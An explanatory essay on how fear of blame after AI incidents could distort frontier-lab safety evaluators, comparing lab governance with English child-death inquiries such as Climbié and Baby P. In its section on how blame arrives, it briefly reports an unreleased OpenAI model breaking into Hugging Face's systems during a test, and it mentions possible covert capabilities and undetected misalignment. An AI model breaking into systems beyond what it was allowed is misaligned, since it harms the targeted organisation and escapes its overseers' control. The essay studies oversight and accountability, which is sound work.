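# How blame after AI incidents could distort the judgments of safety teams

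## Who judges whether an AI system is safe to release, and how does blame reach them?

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ safety teams to find out whether those models are dangerous. A safety team tests a model before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it to the public, and then advises the executives who decide whether to go ahead. Some team members may come from outside testing organisations that the company hires, and some governments run their own testing institutes. An evaluator is anyone in these bodies who judges a model's risk.

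Evaluators will sometimes be wrong, and a model they thought safe will do harm. The public, the courts and the company's managers will then look for someone at fault. Evaluators who expect blame may judge the next model differently, but not necessarily better. The best-documented precedent is child protection, where public inquiries have examined social workers' decisions for decades. Nobody appears to have measured the effect inside an AI company, so any lessons drawn from older professions are inferences.

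### From test to report

Evaluators start with a threat model, which is an account of how harm could come about. In one threat model from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, an AI model gives a novice with basic technical training enough help to make a known biological or chemical weapon, which the tools of 2021 could not have done. OpenAI rates a model that can do this as High in capability, and one that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen as Critical. The company has committed to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out safeguards to match.

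Evaluators then test the model, mostly by proxy measures, and compare its scores with levels fixed beforehand. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, says that a low score can help rule out a danger but a high score does not prove that the danger exists. The team therefore adds attacks by human experts, consultations and slower outside tests. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools may later draw more out of it. The company calls the final assessment a "holistic judgment". When its staff could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, they have sometimes assumed that it had.

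Judging whether an AI system is safe to release is getting harder. In February, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling out such a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The last step is to put the judgment in writing. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the threats, the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rests on a series of claims in graded terms, including that severe, pervasive and so far undetected misalignment, meaning a model with aims its makers did not intend, is "very unlikely". In the limitations section, the company acknowledges that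 its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. After an incident, outsiders can quote even these careful statements against the people who wrote them.

### Who signs

The report informs a go/no-go decision on training, using or releasing the model. Someone other than the evaluator usually makes that decision.

At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders. OpenAI explained when it updated the framework that the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership can reject these recommendations. A board committee oversees major releases, according to a progress note on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

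This arrangement is changing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later the company was still using the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a new model, Astra, in the Critical class for cyberattacks, the first of the company's models to be classified that way. Who does the testing is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and spread the work across existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, and a spokesperson said that the research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

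Anthropic has documented more of its decision process. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues review it for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They must send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to appoint directors. The board and the trust usually only receive these documents, but they must approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models pose much of it anyway.

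Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published less about its approval chain. Its Launch Review forum approves model releases, and Google (2026) describes a council of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, that works alongside it. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the laboratory's rules, a corporate governance body must approve a safety case before the release of a model with critical capabilities. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The newest version of the rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added a section on governance in April. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment.

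Outsiders have gained a limited role in assessing AI systems. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. In September, technology executives had signed a White House accord that promises external assessment, as well as oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Vellante (2026) pointed out in *The AI control gap* that the accord creates no public authority that could compel access or punish a breach.

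Evaluators advise on whether a system is safe to release, but the executives who decide are also responsible for revenue. After a harmful release, executives can blame the evaluators for rating the risk as low, and evaluators can reply that they never approved the release.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose an inspector finds a crack in a bridge and has to say whether traffic may go on using it. If she lets the traffic run and the bridge falls, she has made a miss: she judged something safe that turned out to be dangerous. If she closes a bridge that would have held, that is a false alarm. She cannot know which bridge she has, so she needs a threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which she says no. Say she closes any bridge with more than one chance in a thousand of falling. If she moves to one in ten thousand she will prevent a few more collapses and close a good many more sound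 bridges. (The "capability thresholds" in company documents are something else: levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.)

Everybody hears about the bridge that fell. Nobody hears that the closed one would have stood, because no lorry ever crossed it.

Evaluators of AI are in the same position. A harmful release produces victims and news reports, and somebody traces the harm back to the decision. When a company holds back a model that would have been harmless, no evidence of the error appears. OpenAI, for example, attached stronger safeguards to Astra's release because of the Critical rating. If no large cyberattack follows, we won't be able to tell from its absence whether the safeguards worked or the fear was too great.

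A decision to hold back a model can still make the news. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, on 30 November 2026, that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Readers had no way to learn whether the pause was necessary. If a rival released a similar model and nothing went wrong, that would be only weak evidence that the pause was unnecessary, since the models differ and a rare harm may take years to appear.

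### Blame, accountability and liability

Blame, accountability and legal liability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Blame means holding a person or group at fault for a bad outcome, with some loss of reputation, employment or, in extreme cases, liberty. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can respond, whether or not anyone is at fault. A routine example is Anthropic's chief executive sending the board a decision together with the internal criticism of it. Legal liability is narrower than either, and means that a court or statute requires someone to pay or accept a penalty. It tends to fall on the company, because employers are generally legally responsible for what their staff do at work.

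An evaluator can therefore be heavily blamed without being legally liable. Some rules also make a company pay damages even if no one was careless. The White House accord offers accountability without penalties. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, complained to Vellante about societies that wait for the damage and then rely on civil penalties. He wants government to require responsible conduct beforehand, as it does of banks and power plants.

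In practice, accountability can be hard to distinguish from blame. Anthropic has promised to look back at certain decisions to use a model internally and discuss whether they still appear reasonable given what it has learned since. This is a sensible exercise in ordinary times, but in the week after a disaster, when people are looking for a culprit, it could feel like blame to the person who made the decision.

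### How blame arrives

Blame reaches the people who judge a system's safety fastest through the press. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test in 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, and said that with AI one should expect the unexpected. Constantin found this striking from "the person responsible for predicting what the models will do". This was a mild aside by a journalist, but it attributed a corporate failure to one man. The speed of reporting adds to the problem. In an update to the article on the Preparedness team, the outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing and had not. OpenAI's reply to that article also publicly named, for the first time, the executive to whom the risk leads report, so reporters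 who want to know who missed something will now know whom to call.

Courts, legislators and regulators are slower, and they work from documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Such laws grew partly out of frameworks that companies had adopted voluntarily, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A promise that a safety team helped draft for its own use can thus become the standard for judging the team's employer. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail, and an investigator would presumably ask for that record first after a serious harm.

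Inside the company, safety teams answer to managers who control promotions and budgets and can reorganise a team out of existence. OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Nothing in the reporting suggests that this was a punishment, and nobody appears to have lost a job, but staff could notice the timing. Colleagues can also judge a safety team's work. Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and any member of staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer. The company promises to protect those who report from retaliation, and if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be among those who receive it. These are sound protections for people who raise concerns, but they do less for an evaluator whose honest estimate proves wrong.

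Commercial teams have the opposite complaint, because the expense and delay of safety work are immediate and easy to measure. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill wherever it runs, Constantin reported, and the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". An evaluator who asks for another month of tests is spending other people's money, and one who raises the alarm over several models that then behave well will get a reputation for alarmism. Critics of delay can also argue on safety grounds. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. Outside evaluators face similar pressure, since a company can decline to hire them again. Anthropic's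 policy therefore excludes, as external reviewers, teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

Evaluators who delay a release can expect mild criticism from colleagues within days. Those who miss a danger may never be blamed, but if they are, the blame will come from strangers and could end their careers. Which kind of blame influences evaluators more is an empirical question, and the answer could change just after an incident.

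### What the expectation of blame might do

Blame could make evaluators too cautious. An evaluator who would suffer more for approving a harmful model than for blocking a harmless one may say no at a lower probability of harm than the stakes for everybody else would justify. Evaluators who expect to have to defend a conclusion may also state it more firmly than the evidence allows, whether the conclusion is "safe" or "dangerous". And they may mention doubts only in conversation, because a written reservation about a model that later does harm looks like proof that its author knew. Those doubts then never reach the person who signs off on the release. Excess caution would keep harmless models off the market, while false confidence and hidden doubts could let dangerous ones through. Blame may also do some good, since people who must answer for their mistakes have a reason to look harder.

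Child protection is a useful place to test these suspicions because social workers face a similar problem. Severe harm is rare, the evidence about a family is uncertain, leaving a child in danger and taking one from a safe home both do harm, and public inquiries follow the worst cases that social workers miss. The comparison is imperfect because evaluators advise companies that profit from release, and a single model can reach millions of people. Social workers also decide enough similar cases for researchers to look for a change in their decisions after a scandal, whereas evaluators judge far fewer models, each different from the last.

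## Why do child-death inquiries blame the people nearest the decision?

An inquiry into a child's death begins with the death and works backwards. Investigators first reach the people who last dealt with the child, usually a social worker, a doctor or a police officer, and can name something each of them might have done differently. A councillor who cut a training budget three years earlier is much harder to connect to one child, because the cut affected every family in the borough. Front-line staff therefore tend to get the blame even when investigators try to be fair. The blame does not always stay with them, though, and the people an inquiry criticises most are sometimes not the ones who lose their jobs.

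### From Maria Colwell to Cleveland

Maria Colwell died in January 1973 while social workers from her local council were supervising her care. The report of the inquiry into her death came out in 1974, the year Nigel Parton qualified as a social worker. In *The Politics of Child Protection in England*, Parton (2014) called it the first major official inquiry into an English child abuse scandal, and remembered it as an inquiry into the young profession of social work as well as into one case.

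Eileen Munro, a social work scholar at the London School of Economics, had read every inquiry report since 1973. According to Munro (2005), in *Improving practice*, the Colwell inquiry found faults in the whole system as well as individual failings. Nobody had designed that system with child abuse in mind. Agencies tried to repair it by writing formal procedures for investigating allegations and working together. Later inquiries used those procedures to assess individual staff, and paid at least as much attention to whether staff had followed them as to how well they had judged the case.

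The 1985 report on Jasmine Beckford belongs to this later kind. Jasmine was four when her stepfather killed her. Social workers had sent her home from foster care, but she was still legally in the care of Brent council in London. The inquiry team, led by the barrister Louis Blom-Cooper, called her death a predictable and preventable homicide and criticised the social workers for focusing more on the parents than on the child. Gillingham and Whittaker (2022), in *How Can Research and Theory Enhance Understanding of Professional Decision-Making in Reviews*, describe Blom-Cooper's approach as legalistic. An investigator who takes this approach sees gaps in the law and proposes more laws and procedures.

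Two years later, the press and politicians condemned professionals for removing too many children. In Cleveland, in north-east England, two paediatricians diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children within a few months in 1987, and social workers took many of them from their parents. The courts later sent most of the children home. A judge, Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, led the inquiry. The Beckford case was a miss, whereas Cleveland looked to the public like a long run of false alarms. False alarms seldom cause a scandal, but in Cleveland dozens of families in one area had lost their children at about the same time, and they found a local member of parliament to speak for them.

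Munro describes the result as a swing. After a death, social workers remove more children, on weaker evidence, until the public begins to fear that officials are breaking up families too readily. Then the priority returns to keeping families together, and more children stay in dangerous homes.

### Victoria Climbié

Victoria Climbié was seven when her great-aunt brought her from France to London in April 1999. The great-aunt had promised Victoria's parents in the Ivory Coast that their daughter would get an education. Instead, she and her partner kept Victoria tied up in a bath, and beat and starved her until she died the following February. A court convicted both of murder.

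The government asked Lord Laming to lead a public inquiry. *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) reports that four social services departments, three housing authorities and two police child protection teams had known of Victoria, and that two hospitals had admitted her on suspicion of deliberate harm. Counsel to the inquiry counted 12 occasions when somebody could have stepped in. Haringey, the London borough responsible for her at the end, closed her file on the day she died.

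Laming thought the front-line work very poor, but wrote that "the greatest failure rests with the managers and senior members" of the authorities. He also noted that Haringey had suspended and disciplined several junior staff while some of its most senior officers moved on to other, presumably better-paid, jobs. Haringey's former chief executive told the inquiry that, resources aside, he could not think of anything else he could have done. Victoria's father was glad that some of those involved had lost their jobs but, The Independent reported, he asked, "How about the people at the top?" The trade magazine Community Care saw Laming's report as an attempt to break with more than 30 earlier ones, in which investigators had sometimes criticised managers and councillors but this had seldom done them lasting harm.

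Lisa Arthurworrey, Victoria's social worker, faced more serious consequences than most. Haringey suspended her in October 2000 and dismissed her in September 2002, four months before Laming reported. The government then put her on a list of people barred from working with children. She appealed to the Care Standards Tribunal, which heard such cases, and the government accused her there of eleven kinds of misconduct. In *Lisa Arthurworry v Secretary of State for Education and Skills* (2005), the tribunal rejected all eleven accusations.

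The tribunal called her naive and found that she had interviewed Victoria poorly, which she admitted. But when her manager gave her the case, she had been qualified for only about two years and had never completed a formal investigation into whether a child was at risk. Munro adds that she was responsible for 19 families, seven more than the staff handbook allowed, and received thirty minutes of supervision on the case in 211 days. The tribunal compared her to the most junior member of a team "attempting to retain a hold on an errant hot-air balloon" after everyone else had lost interest. The judges wrote that her failure to ask the first hospital for more information might look like a mistake in hindsight, but was not misconduct.

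Her return to the profession took years longer. The social work regulator refused to register her in December 2006, and she went back to the Care Standards Tribunal (2008). She won again, though Community Care reported that the tribunal recommended retraining, close supervision and a psychiatric assessment first. The regulator eventually registered her, according to *Climbie social worker finally wins right to re-register as a social worker*, by the BASW, the professional association that had supported her case.

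The social worker, Arthurworrey, was not found to have committed misconduct, but a manager was. In *Mairs v Secretary of State for Education and Skills* (2004), the tribunal found misconduct by Angella Mairs, a team manager who supervised Arthurworrey for one session in November 1999, because she did not look in Victoria's file during the session, although it was within reach. The tribunal judged this "not grave", given the chaos in the office and the short notice she had, and took her off the barred list too.

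The Mairs judgment also shows how the prospect of blame can distort the evidence an inquiry depends on. The two women gave incompatible accounts of their meeting. The tribunal thought that neither really remembered it, and that each had convinced herself of a version that limited her own responsibility. Organisations also protect themselves. The medical director of one of the hospitals told Laming that others in the health service had advised him to commission an outside inquiry because "it will protect your position".

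### The smudged fax

One episode in the case shows how much the meaning of an error depends on where an investigator stops asking questions. In August 1999 Arthurworrey received a 20-page fax from the first hospital to admit Victoria, which had taken about two weeks to reach her. On the covering page a doctor had written that a consultant put the scratch marks down to scabies, a skin infection, and that this was "no longer a child protection issue". The medical notes behind it, which included drawings of the marks on Victoria's body, recorded suspicions of abuse but were very hard to read. Arthurworrey read the covering page and skimmed the rest.

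Researchers who study accidents in aviation and medicine call this account the "first story". It describes what somebody did and when a different action would have changed the outcome. The "second story" explains why the action made sense at the time. *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection* (Munro, 2018) uses the fax to explain the difference. Haringey's fax machine had needed servicing for some time and was smudging everything it printed. The one legible page contained a doctor's assurance, and Arthurworrey had other urgent cases. She also told the tribunal that she had taken the fax to her supervisor, who flicked through it and said that sending Victoria home had obviously been right.

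The second story does not fully clear her. She conceded to the tribunal that she could have made time to read the fax, and the day she found it does not seem to have been especially busy. Munro herself said it was debatable how far the explanation excuses her. Laming thought the failure very poor practice, but Haringey's disciplinary panel declined to dismiss her for it, partly because the fax was unclear and misleading.

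But the two stories lead to different fixes. If Haringey had accepted only the first, it would have replaced the social worker and kept the fax machine, and the next social worker would have received the same grey pages. Munro objects to blaming one person mainly on practical grounds, because the organisation then stops looking for whatever would lead a second person into the same mistake.

Gillingham and Whittaker wrote a fuller second story about a boy they call Jack, whom his mother's partner killed shortly before his second birthday. Whittaker had reviewed more than 2,400 pages of records as an expert for the court. The staff who visited the family had recorded very little about Jack himself, though their law and procedures put the child's welfare first. An investigator who looked only at the rules would have found them shockingly negligent. But earlier research had found that staff in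 many other cases also shifted their attention to the adults, so this was a known weakness of the work and not peculiar to this team. The staff also found the mother's apparent openness reassuring, as social workers in other studies did with parents.

A sceptic could object that a sufficiently well-read expert can find a sympathetic second story for almost anyone, and also knows how the case ended. I think a second story therefore needs checking like any other account. Investigators can establish the condition of a fax machine and the size of a caseload. It is harder to establish what a person believed at the time, especially when her job depends on the answer.

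### Why the first story comes so easily

Every cause of a death has an earlier cause, so an investigation has no objective stopping point. Drawing on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, Munro explains that investigators may stop because they have found something they can fix, or because they have run out of time or money. Most often they stop when they find something abnormal but familiar that seems to explain the death. In child protection, this is usually a professional's mistake. The mistake also identifies someone to blame, which Munro thinks a shocked public still needs after the killer has been convicted.

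In 1999 she examined 45 British inquiry reports and found that about 75% concluded that professional error had contributed significantly to the failure to protect the child. About 25% found that professionals could not have predicted the danger. One of these concerned Liam Johnson, who died in London in 1989. His member of parliament had demanded an inquiry, arguing that the death proved something had gone very wrong, but the inquiry team concluded that no professional deserved blame.

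The 75% counts the conclusions of people who already knew that a child had died, and it covers only cases that ended badly enough for an inquiry, so it is not an error rate for social workers. The same errors presumably occur in many cases where the child comes to no harm, but nobody holds an inquiry into those. Munro also points out that investigators blamed human error for similar shares of plane crashes and anaesthesia accidents until engineers began to ask why competent people kept making the same mistakes.

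Knowing the outcome distorts judgment in two ways, which psychologists have separated by experiment. The first is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. He didn't tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different ending was the true one. All the students then estimated from the account how likely each ending had been. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave the reported ending too high a probability.

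The second is outcome bias, which means rating the same decision as worse because it happened to end badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested it in five experiments published in 1988. In one of their cases, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision as better when they read that the man recovered than when they read that he died, although those who were asked agreed that the outcome should not count. In ordinary life a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision, because we seldom know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving participants all the information the doctor had.

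Neither experiment concerned child protection or AI, and students filling in questionnaires have less time and less evidence than a judge. But lawyers and officials reason this way about real cases. The tribunal that found Mairs's misconduct had put Victoria at risk held that a proper supervision session would "certainly" have led to a child protection conference, a formal meeting of everyone involved. It reasoned that an experienced chairman would have gone back to the medical evidence and recommended emergency protection, and that Victoria would quickly have left the flat. Each step is plausible, but before Victoria died a consultant had examined her and diagnosed scabies, and a second hospital had let her go home, so a conference might have gone wrong too.

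Newspaper readers see less of the evidence than any tribunal does. Ten years after the Baby P case, Warner argued that coverage of child deaths puts politicians and the public in the position of perfect decision-makers, who know with certainty how somebody could have prevented the death.

### Baby P

Peter Connelly, whom the press could at first call only "Baby P", died in August 2007 at 17 months. He also lived in Haringey and was on a child protection plan, a formal programme of visits and checks for a child at risk. According to Parton, professionals had been in contact with the family more than 60 times. Two days before he died, a hospital doctor missed his broken spine.

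The public learned most of this only when the trial of the adults in his home ended on 11 November 2008. The Sun, then the best-selling daily newspaper, campaigned for the professionals to lose their jobs and delivered a petition that it said had 1.5 million signatures. The minister responsible, Ed Balls, ordered inspectors to report on Haringey within three weeks instead of the usual five months.

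Sharon Shoesmith was Haringey's director of children's services. Her post existed because of the response to Victoria Climbié's death. Laming had called for a clear line of accountability, and Parliament made one person in each area responsible for children's services. On 1 December Balls received the inspectors' report, which severely criticised management but named nobody. The inspectors also met him that morning and criticised Shoesmith personally, and she had no chance to reply. Within hours he removed her from the post and told a press conference that she should receive no compensation. Haringey dismissed her later that month.

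In May 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Shoesmith v Ofsted & Others* (2011) that the director's removal and dismissal were both unlawful. The government had argued that she was accountable for the service, so nobody needed to examine whether she was personally at fault. The judges thought the government had misunderstood accountability, which requires a person to explain a state of affairs and must therefore include a chance to do so. "'Accountability' is not synonymous with 'Heads must roll'", wrote Lord Justice Maurice Kay. He said she was entitled to be treated fairly and not "simply and summarily scapegoated". The court took no view on whether she deserved to lose her job. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Personnel Today's *Supreme Court rejects appeal against Sharon Shoesmith ruling*.

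The ruling matters for any organisation that makes a named officer answerable for safety, as some AI companies have done. Having a single responsible person makes it easier to find out who knew what, but it also gives a minister or a board somebody to dismiss quickly.

Haringey dismissed four more people in April 2009, from the deputy director down to Peter's social worker, Maria Ward, and her team manager, Gillie Christou. Parton notes that managers as senior as Shoesmith and her deputy had never before lost their jobs over an apparent failure of child protection. Two doctors were also suspended from the medical register.

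The cases of Ward and Christou come unusually close to showing what publicity alone can do. Haringey had already given both of them written warnings in May 2008, nine months after Peter's death, for poor record-keeping and other procedural faults. Shoesmith had assured Ward that she would not lose her job. After the trial, a new director took over, and an outside investigator called the first proceedings unsafe, unsound and inadequate. Haringey then brought more serious charges. Ward should have seen Peter every fortnight but had not seen him between 20 June and 10 July 2007, and she had not checked where the family was when they were out of contact for twelve days. Haringey dismissed both women for gross misconduct.

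Peter had died before both sets of proceedings, so knowledge of the outcome cannot by itself explain why the first ended in a warning and the second in dismissal. New facts don't explain most of the change either, because the investigator accepted that managers had known of the more serious matters the first time. The obvious difference is that the country had since heard about the case. But Haringey also had new managers, and the first proceedings may have been too lenient, perhaps because a department was judging its own staff. In *Christou & Anor v London Borough of Haringey* (2012), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a majority decision that the dismissals were fair. The Court of Appeal agreed the following year, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal rejects unfair dismissal claim by Baby P social workers*.

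### What the inquiries got right

Some of these inquiries did expose real negligence, and the Climbié inquiry exposed a great deal. Laming acknowledged the risk of hindsight in his opening pages but argued that this case was different, because none of the missed opportunities had required great skill or much time. Sometimes a manager needed only to open a file. A senior police officer said that his own force's investigation "did not get to B" in the A to Z of such work. Even Munro, a critic of inquiries, thought practice in this case was far worse than in any other report she had read.

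Laming also documented under-funding, short staffing and weak leadership, which individual workers could not have put right. Felicity Collier, who ran an adoption and fostering charity, predicted in Community Care's *Behind the headlines* that it would never again be acceptable to put all the blame on front-line staff and junior managers. Five years later, the Baby P campaign did blame people at the top, but without sparing those at the bottom. Some managers could also say that the Department of Health used to criticise them for spending on child protection at the expense of broader help for families.

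A further defence is that governments did not carry out the inquiries' recommendations. Reder and Duncan (2004) argued that earlier investigators had already identified the need for better training, practice and resources, and that nobody had adequately acted on it. If they are right, part of the fault lies with those who received the reports. Munro, however, objects to the questions investigators asked. Laming concluded his account by saying he remained amazed that nobody had followed fairly simple procedures. Munro would have started there and asked why so many people in so many agencies had failed to do simple things.

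### From report to rulebook

Laming made 108 recommendations and hoped that his report would be "the last of its kind" (Burrell, 2003, *This is a reproach to everyone with responsibility for child safety*). The government merged children's social work with education in new departments and introduced new computer systems for recording and sharing information. Munro saw a pattern that went back decades. After each scandal, the authorities punished the culprits, wrote more detailed instructions and checked more closely that staff followed them. Every new form had a sensible purpose but took time to fill in. Munro cited research finding that social workers' time in direct contact with families had fallen from 30% to 11% as the paperwork grew.

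In June 2010 a new government asked Munro to review child protection in England. Her first report, *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, describes a rule that went wrong. Officials had worried, reasonably, that cases were drifting while children might be in danger, so they set deadlines for assessing a child's needs. Inspectors then measured whether councils met the deadlines, and staff became preoccupied with finishing on time and paid less attention to the quality of the assessment. A worker who had completed every form could show an inquiry that they had followed the rules, and Munro wrote that for some professionals, following rules could seem less risky than taking personal responsibility for a judgment.

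Her final report followed in 2011. She later summarised the evidence as showing that the blame culture had contributed to people avoiding professional judgment and treating guidance as fixed rules. This finding about motives rests largely on what people in the field told the review, which had received more than 450 submissions by its first report. Staff who dislike paperwork have a reason to say that it harms children, but directors made the complaint as well as social workers, and Laming had heard much the same when he returned to the subject in 2009. There are figures on the separate question of whether fear of blame also changed how many children social workers sought to remove from their families.

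Recent national reviews have concentrated on systems. Since 2018 the independent Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel has overseen reviews of the most serious cases. In 2022, after the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson, it looked mainly at how agencies shared information and worked together. In February 2026, in *National review calls for urgent action to protect vulnerable unborn babies*, the panel reported on Victoria Marten, a baby who died in early 2023 after her parents hid her birth and evaded the authorities. It concluded that nobody could have predicted her death, but that earlier and better coordinated work with the parents, who had concealed other pregnancies and lost other children to care, might have made a difference. Both can be true because a service can reduce a danger without being able to predict which family it will affect. The panel's recommendations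 included clearer national guidance, new protocols for concealed pregnancies and formal arrangements for passing on information when a family moves.

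## What did the blame do to decisions about children?

An English council that wants to take a child into care, or to supervise a family under a court order, must make a care application to a family court. The council must usually show that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because of the care the parents give. A public body, the Children and Family Court Advisory and Support Service (Cafcass), then appoints a guardian, an experienced social worker who represents the child and checks the council's plans. Cafcass takes part in virtually every case, so its records give a monthly count of care applications.

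### The "Baby Peter effect"

Cafcass received 6,323 care applications in the year to March 2008 and 6,488 the year after. The number then jumped to 8,832 in 2009–10 and reached 10,218 in 2011–12, according to *Three weeks in November... three years on* (Guy, Blessington and Green, 2012), a study for Cafcass. Over the four years the rate rose from 5.8 to 9.2 applications for every 10,000 children, so a growing child population does not explain the increase. Fourteen councils, however, ended the period with a lower rate than they started with.

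Peter Connelly died in August 2007, but care applications fell slightly in the last three months of that year. They jumped after the trial in November 2008. Community Care reported that councils made 496 applications in October 2008. CYP Now's *Care proceeding applications soar after Baby P case* (2009) gives 592 for November, 716 for December and 739 for the following March. Other reports put December at 693 or 719, probably because Cafcass went on adding late entries. Family Law's *Care applications increase by 66%* (2009) reports that Cafcass's chief executive, Anthony Douglas, wrote about a possible "Baby P effect" on 23 November, less than two weeks after the trial.

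The dates don't quite show that social workers ignored the death and responded only to the blame. Few people outside Haringey knew about Peter before November 2008, so a social worker in Leeds had nothing to respond to. When the news came, it brought both a summary of the official review, from which other councils could learn, and a campaign to have the people responsible dismissed. Either might have led a social worker to go back to an old file.

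### Had new court rules held applications back?

Some councils had a different explanation. In April 2008 the government introduced the Public Law Outline, court rules that required councils to do more of the preparation before they applied, and also made councils pay the full cost of the proceedings. A legal team leader put the fees at £2,225 to start a case, £700 for a later hearing and £1,900 for a final one. Councils might have put off applications because of the work and expense, then caught up in the winter, when Peter's case happened to be in the news.

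Macleod, Hart and colleagues examined this possibility for the Local Government Association in *The Impact of the Baby Peter Case on Applications for Care Orders* (2010). Their quarterly figures show a steep fall in applications when the rules came in.

| Quarter | Care applications in England | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2007 | 1,582 | |
| July–September 2007 | 1,630 | Peter Connelly dies (August) |
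| October–December 2007 | 1,471 | |
| January–March 2008 | 1,552 | |
| April–June 2008 | 1,148 | New court rules and fees (April) |
| July–September 2008 | 1,457 | |
| October–December 2008 | 1,800 | Trial ends, press campaign begins (November) |
| January–March 2009 | 2,069 | |
| April–June 2009 | 2,087 | |
| July–September 2009 | 2,171 | |
| October–December 2009 | 2,185 | |

The rules clearly affected the number of applications, which fell by 26% in one quarter and had begun to recover before the Baby P case was widely known outside Haringey. The total for 2008–09 looks ordinary because the dip in the spring and the surge in the winter nearly cancelled each other out.

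But a backlog could explain only a temporary rise in applications. Before the rules changed, councils were making about 1,560 applications a quarter. Between April and September 2008 they made roughly 510 fewer in total than they would have at that rate. Over the next six months they made about 750 more, which would have been more than enough to clear the backlog. Applications then kept rising, and by the end of 2009 they were 40% above the old level.

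London provides a rough check. Its boroughs had helped to pilot the new rules from April 2007, and it was the only part of local government where applications didn't dip in the spring of 2008, so it should have had little catching up to do. Yet Cafcass's borough figures add up to about 870 applications in 2007–08, 1,160 in 2008–09 and 1,400 in 2009–10, a rise of about 60% in two years, against 40% for England as a whole. The check is imperfect because the pilot may have held London's numbers down in 2007–08 and because Peter had lived there. In Haringey, his borough, applications went from 40 to 99.

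Council staff also suggested other causes, including a rising number of births, the recession, and police forces that had begun to pass on every suspected case of domestic violence. Any of these might have pushed applications up over several years, but they could not easily have produced a 44% rise between October and December 2008. Later figures have less to do with one case. By 2012 guardians were also pointing to cuts in family support and to a better understanding of what neglect does to small children, so fear of the press probably does not account for all of the 10,218 applications in 2011–12.

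### Were the extra applications mistakes?

A rise in applications could mean that councils were taking safe families to court, or that they had stopped leaving children in danger. Both explanations fit the totals, so Cafcass asked the guardians.

Its first survey, published in 2009, covered applications from 11 to 30 November 2008, the three weeks after the story broke. The guardians thought 2.4% of the applications were premature and 43.9% were late. The second survey covered the same three weeks of 2011, and guardians judged 4.1% premature and 28.8% late. If they were right, councils hardly ever went to court too soon, even at the height of the press campaign, and their most common error was still to wait too long.

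Most of the guardians in the first survey thought that the publicity had made councils act on families who already met the legal test for an application, not that councils had lowered the test. Cafcass described the rise as "a shift in intervention thresholds", in a statement that Family Law carried. The two accounts are compatible, because a council can go to court earlier without any change in what the court requires.

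The speed of the surge also suggests that councils were returning to old cases. A newly reported family usually takes months to reach court, so Macleod and colleagues reasoned that social workers must already have known many of the children in the first wave. In the 2009 survey, 36% of the children had been involved with the council for more than five years.

I would put less weight on the 2.4% than Cafcass did, because it represents only two cases out of 82. Only 55 of the 269 guardians in the sample (20.4%) replied, and they may have differed from those who did not. The second survey had a much better response rate, with replies from 203 of 246 guardians.

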